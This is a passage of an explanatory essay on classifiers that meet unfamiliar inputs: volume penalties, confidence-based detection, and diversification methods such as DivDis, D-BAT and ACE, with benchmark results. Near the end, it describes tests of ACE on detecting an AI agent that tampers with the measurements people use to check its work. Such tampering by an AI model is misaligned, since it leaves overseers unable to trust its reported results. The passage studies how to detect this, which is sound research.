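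*Open-Category Classification*, an essay on LessWrong, mentions a formal version of this idea called Knows What It Knows, in which a learner avoids mistakes by deferring to a person a limited number of times. According to the essay, nobody knows an efficient way to do this for classifiers as complex as neural networks. If any classifier could be a candidate, those that fit the training examples would split evenly on every new input, so the learner would have to ask about each one.

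Caution also fails if the correct rule isn't among the candidates. Suppose the correct rule is "sunny or warm". When the learner is told that a cold, sunny day was good, it eliminates every candidate except "sunny". It then stops asking and wrongly rejects every warm, cloudy day.

### A class for everything else

*Open-Category Classification* proposes a classifier with an extra label, "unknown". Ordinary training on examples of unknown things wouldn't work well, because they have nothing in common except that they aren't in the known classes. The essay quotes a remark that a learner given five burritos should look for a category that covers as little else as possible but still includes a new burrito that isn't molecularly identical to one of the five.

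To get this behaviour, the essay penalises the volume of input space that the known classes occupy. In additive form, the total loss is

L(y, f(x)) + λR(θ) + g(V),

where L is the usual loss on a labelled example, R measures the complexity of the classifier, V is the share of the input space that gets a known label, and g turns that share into a number large enough to matter. The complexity penalty discourages a contorted region that contains only the training images. The volume penalty may leave a few unusual cats outside the "cat" region, but if more cats like them join the training set, their combined loss eventually makes it worth expanding. A reader points out that the penalty has to be added. If it multiplied the loss, the classifier could reach zero by calling everything unknown.

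V is easy to calculate for a decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of yes/no questions. If a tree labels a one-pixel picture "cat" whenever its brightness is 200 or more, the cat region contains 56 of the 256 possible values, or about 22%. A neural network has no explicit list of regions to measure, and random sampling reveals little about the regions around real photographs, because a random picture will practically never land in them. The essay, which describes no experiments, suggests compressing pictures to a short list of numbers and measuring volume in that smaller space, although the amount of computation still grows exponentially with the length of the list.

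Even an exact measure of volume would do little about the altered panda. Images that close to the training images fill so little of the input space that a classifier could give all of them the wrong known label and barely increase its penalty. The penalty is meant for static, molecular smiley faces and other inputs far from the examples, where current networks assign labels freely.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

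Rejecting any input on which the classifier's confidence is low is simpler, but it fails when the classifier is confident about inputs unlike its training examples. The CIFAR-10 network that Hein and colleagues tested was 80.0% confident on average about photographs of house numbers, so a cut-off at 70% would have let through at least a third of them. A higher cut-off would catch more of them but would also reject more of the images that the network was trained to label. No useful cut-off would stop the noise images that the researchers had altered to raise the confidence to almost 100%.

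Confidence is also misleading when two features predict the training labels equally well. A network that has learned to tell cows from camels by grass and sand may label a cow in the desert a camel with high confidence, because it uses only the background, which is clearly sand.

A detector trained to recognise unfamiliar inputs can use more than the classifier's confidence. *Open-Category Classification* describes work from 2017 in which Yu and colleagues generated artificial examples to teach a classifier the difference between seen and unseen data, with moderate success. But such a detector is also a learned classifier, and its boundary has errors that a search can look for. It also has to distinguish changes that matter from those that don't, such as a new colour of car.

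*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* approaches the problem through disagreement. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) trains additional classifiers to give the correct labels on familiar data while contradicting a target label on each new input. With C labels, the loss for contradicting label y is

−(1/(C − 1)) Σ ln p_c,

where the sum runs over every label c except y. If the labels are "panda", "gibbon" and "dog" and the target is "panda", the loss is lowest when the new classifier gives half of the probability to each of the other two. Contradiction should be hard to learn where the familiar examples settle the answer, and easy where they don't. In effect, the method tries to build the second world from the poodle argument. If it succeeds, the examples were not enough.

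### Concepts whose features come apart

Once there are two classifiers that fit the training examples, a person can choose between them. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman have developed a broader programme of this kind at the company Aligned AI. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes the programme and defines concept extrapolation as taking a concept, feature or goal from a narrow context and extending it safely to a more general one. This is needed when features that used to go together no longer do, a problem known as model splintering. For example, doctors once defined death as the heart stopping, which worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain all went together. Surgeons can now stop a patient's heart and restart it, so a police robot that still used the old definition would arrest them.

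In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview by Daniel Filan, Armstrong uses pairs of handwritten digits to explain the programme's central difficulty. Each picture shows either a 0 above a 0, labelled "zero", or a 1 above a 1, labelled "one". People see two possible rules, which are to label by the top digit or by the bottom digit. But hundreds of features fit the labels, because a classifier could also use the upper left curve of the top 0, or any other piece of either digit.

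Unlabelled pictures can narrow down the candidate rules. If many of them show a 0 above a 1 or a 1 above a 0, the top and bottom digits can differ, but each digit is still whole. Hundreds of possible rules then reduce to two that matter, one based on the top digit and one based on the bottom digit. If the pictures instead combined the left half of one digit with the right half of another, the two rules that mattered would be based on the left and right halves. The unlabelled pictures show which differences between the rules affect how pictures are classified, but not which rule the teacher meant.

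Aligned AI turned this into a public test, described in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. In the labelled photographs, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written across it and every unsmiling face has "SAD". The unlabelled photographs include all four combinations. An algorithm must produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word, without being told that these are the features. The mix rate is the share of unlabelled photographs in which face and word conflict, and a lower mix rate makes the task harder.

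The score is the accuracy of the two classifiers, averaged over equal numbers of all four combinations. If both rely only on the word, one is always right and the other is right half the time, so scores up to 75% mean little. The company's own method reached 92.5% at a mix rate of 10%, and averaged 90.3% over mix rates from zero to 30%.

Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated the tank legend in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*. They fine-tuned a CLIP network on pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days, and it learned to classify by brightness. Their software then produced a second classifier that also fitted the labels. The two unlabelled images on which the classifiers disagreed most were enough to show that the second one detected tanks. The demonstration is hard to assess because the post gives no accuracy figures and doesn't explain the method.

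### How DivDis works

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) describe a method of this kind in full in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several heads. The heads share the layers that process the image, but each has its own final layer and gives its own answer. In their running example, all the labelled cows stand on grass and all the labelled camels on sand, while the unlabelled images include a few cows in the desert.

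The first stage minimises

Σ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ D(fᵢ).

L(fᵢ) is the usual loss of head i on the labelled images, so every head has to fit them. I(fᵢ, fⱼ) is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled images, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. D(fᵢ) measures how far the proportions of head i's answers on the unlabelled images differ from expected proportions, such as those in the labelled set. Without this term, a head could differ from the others by calling every unlabelled image a cow. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the last two terms.

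If p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled images that the first head labels a and the second labels b, the mutual information is

I = Σ p(a, b) ln[p(a, b)/(p(a)p(b))].

Suppose two heads each label half of the images as cows. If they always agree, their mutual information I is ln 2, or about 0.69. It is the same if they always disagree, because either head's answer still determines the other's. It is zero only when their answers are independent, which here means that they agree on half of the images. Lee and colleagues want independence because a head that reverses another's answers on the unlabelled images may be using exactly the same features.

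In the second stage, the algorithm ranks the unlabelled images by how strongly the heads disagree, and a person labels the top few. The head that classifies the most of these correctly becomes the classifier. A single labelled image, such as a cow in the desert, can be enough to choose. A person can also choose a head without new labels by looking at heat maps of the parts of an image that each head relies on, but this works only for features that people can see. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) points out that one automatic method for finding a network's concepts would detect a tag in the corner of an image but miss a slight blur. Labelling disputed images avoids this problem because nobody has to know why the heads disagree.

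Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds, which has pictures of land and water birds against land and water backgrounds. In their hardest version, every labelled bird has the matching background. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. DivDis reached 82.4% with two heads and 16 new labels, compared with 34.8% for two separately trained networks. Choosing the better of the two separate networks raised accuracy only to 36.0%, evidently because both had learned the background. With four new labels, DivDis did better than two methods that retrained a network on 128.

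On the stacked pictures of digits and vehicles that Shah and colleagues had used to show simplicity bias, DivDis classified over 75% correctly by the vehicle, while the other methods did no better than guessing. It also reached 90.4% on tumour images from a hospital absent from its labelled data, 3.7 points more than the next best method. It did less well on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which the labelled data include some exceptions to the misleading pattern. Its accuracy on the worst group was 55.0%, against 81.1% for an existing method called JTT. But JTT needed group labels to find good settings, and without them it fell to 40.6%, while DivDis stayed at 55.0%.

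### Later comparisons

Independence is the right goal only if the features are independent in the unlabelled images. Suppose animal and background conflict in 10% of them, half with a cow on sand and half with a camel on grass. Then the mutual information between a perfect animal classifier and a perfect background classifier is 0.37, and the penalty would push the heads away from both, toward classifiers that disagree on more than 10% of the images.

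*Agree to Disagree* (2022) introduced a rival method, D-BAT, which trains classifiers one after another. For two labels, its penalty on each unlabelled image is −ln[p₁(0)p₂(1) + p₁(1)p₂(0)], where p₁(y) and p₂(y) are the probabilities the two classifiers give to label y. The penalty is lowest when the classifiers confidently disagree on every unlabelled image, so D-BAT works best at a different mix rate, 100%.

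In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) confirmed both optima on the digits and vehicles. Each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy away from its best mix rate. The researchers always counted the better of the candidates, so poor choices in the second stage can't explain the loss. On Waterbirds and a collection of household objects, replacing the best network with the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Which network was best also depended on the unlabelled images. With one set, D-BAT reached 89.2% using a simple network and 56.7% using a ResNet-18. With another set and the same labelled images, it reached 55.4% using the simple network and 77.0% using the ResNet-18.

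*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) presents a full method from the concept extrapolation programme. ACE trains the heads to disagree only on the images where they already come closest to disagreeing. The user sets a lower bound on the mix rate. With 1,000 unlabelled images and a bound of 10%, the algorithm finds the 50 images that the first head is most likely to label 0 while the second labels them 1, and trains both heads to be more confident in those labels. It does the same for the 50 images most likely to receive the reverse labels. In practice, the bound starts at zero and rises during training, and the algorithm reselects the images for every batch.

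If ACE's bound doesn't exceed the true mix rate, the correct pair of classifiers gets the lowest possible loss. With DivDis and D-BAT, the correct pair doesn't get the lowest loss at most mix rates. Averaged over six collections of images and text, ACE with a bound of 10% did best at a mix rate of 10%, and ACE with a bound of 50% did best at mix rates of 50% or more. With the 50% bound, ACE did badly when the true mix rate was below 50%.

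The table gives results for ordinary Waterbirds, in which a few labelled birds have the wrong background. An ideal method would produce one head for the bird and one for the background.

| Method | Bird | Background | Bird, worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, bound of 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
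| ACE, bound of 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

ACE's clearest advantage is in recovering the background. Its lead over DivDis on the worst combination is smaller than the variation between runs. Lee and colleagues reported 81.0% to 85.6% for DivDis on the same measure, depending on how they tuned it, so the set-up seems to matter more than the choice between the two methods. Daniels and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, and Aligned AI provided part of their funding.

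They also tested ACE on a problem in which an AI agent may tamper with the measurements that people use to check its work. None of the labelled cases involve tampering, so "the measurements look good" and "the outcome is good" always agree in them. The score is the chance that a detector ranks a real success above a faked one. On one of two tasks, the best method scored 98.5% and ACE came within one percentage point of it. On the other, ACE beat the simpler baselines. The best method looks for signs of tampering in the separate measurements, which ACE doesn't use.

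*Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) trained groups of classifiers on labels from people who disagreed with one another. It found that whether to encourage the classifiers to disagree or agree depends on the structure of the people's disagreement.

### Who picks the features

In nearly all of these tests, researchers built the data around two features and then checked whether the heads found them. Armstrong says that choosing two is a human judgement about which features are important. One reader of the benchmark asked what would stop contestants from cropping the photographs so that one classifier saw only faces and the other only words. The answer was that this would be cheating, because it uses knowledge of what the features are. Another reader replied that someone buying a safety system would want it to include as much of that knowledge as possible.

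Without such knowledge, the number of candidates doubles with every unlabelled image, because a large enough network can give the image either label and still fit the labelled data. Requiring the candidates to differ doesn't ensure that any of them is good. Suppose the correct answer to each of two disputed images is "yes". The candidates "yes, no", "no, yes" and "no, no" each differ from the others on at least one image, and none gets more than half right. Benoit and colleagues prove more generally that 2n − 1 candidates can all differ from each other on at least half of n images without any of them doing better than guessing.

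More heads didn't help in their experiments either. On Waterbirds, with the second-best network for each method, D-BAT got 57.1% on the worst combination whether it had two, three, four or five candidates, and DivDis stayed between 48.4% and 51.7%. The basic form of ACE becomes unwieldy with more heads because its loss has a separate term for each way the heads can disagree, which means two terms for two heads and 1,022 for ten.

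Choosing among many candidates takes relatively few labels if each new label eliminates about half of them. Armstrong therefore considers asking a person a stopgap for present systems, and thinks the harder problem is getting the right extrapolation among the candidates. He says most of the problem is already solved if a machine's remaining candidates are videos of happy people and actual happy people. The machine could also act only in ways that satisfy both candidates, which amounts to abstaining on cases where they disagree.

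One of ACE's basic limitations, according to Daniels and colleagues, is that two heads may come to disagree because of an irrelevant feature while both still fit the labelled data. In the interview, Filan pressed a version of this objection using the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that keeps getting longer. Because the record is longer each day than ever before, any concept has a possible extension that reverses when the record reaches a certain length. Armstrong compares this to "grue" and would ignore such extensions unless there was evidence for them. He suggests building in that judgement through a preference for simplicity and people's own views about how their values should behave, both of which are inductive biases that somebody has to supply.

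### Whether the telling cases are there

All of these methods depend on unlabelled data in which the features indicate different labels. At a mix rate of zero, an animal classifier and a background classifier give identical answers on every available image, so nothing in training moves the heads toward either one. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a way to do without a separate unlabelled set, but labelled images alone can't distinguish between classifiers that agree on all of them.

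The mix rate is usually unknown. Daniels and colleagues suggest training ACE with a range of bounds and choosing the highest that doesn't sharply increase the loss on held-out data. This gave a strong signal on artificial images and a moderate one on realistic ones. But they chose the threshold for "sharply" using the true mix rates and test results, which a user wouldn't have.

Ordinary unlabelled photographs probably wouldn't help with the panda. The visible animal and the faint patterns that predict its label occur together in them, so a head that used one would rarely contradict a head that used the other. Researchers could add altered images to the unlabelled set, but only with the kinds of alteration they had thought of. The molecular smiley face is a harder case, because no examples exist until a machine can make one. Aligned AI says it aims for a method that could detect the difference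 between such features from a single image, or from one that the system only predicts it might meet.

### Extending a concept in stages

New cases usually arrive over time, and a system that classifies each one before seeing the next may learn a different concept from one that considers them all together. Armstrong's learner who accepts wolves as dogs ends up with the concept "dogs and wolves". In *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?*, he notes that the learner could instead have excluded Saint Bernards at the intermediate stage and ended up with "small dogs".

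The same thing can happen with a simple algorithm. Suppose each animal has a single measurement, with a known dog at 0 and a known non-dog at 20, and the learner gives each new animal the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. If it uses only the two original examples, it labels an animal at 8 a dog and one at 13 a non-dog. Now suppose it adds each new animal to its examples as soon as it has labelled it. The labels then depend on which animal comes first. If 8 comes first, it is labelled a dog, and 13 is then closer to 8 than to 20, so it is labelled a dog too. If 13 comes first, it is labelled a non-dog, and 8 is then closer to 13 than to 0, so it is also labelled a non-dog.

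Asking a person at each stage helps only if the person's answers don't drift too. In Armstrong's example, people grow comfortable with the enlarged category and treat it as the new meaning of "dog". Returning to the original examples whenever new cases arrive would prevent this, but it would also discard any deliberate improvements. For example, the modern definition of death developed in stages, as medicine produced cases that the old one didn't cover, and few people would want to return to the old one.
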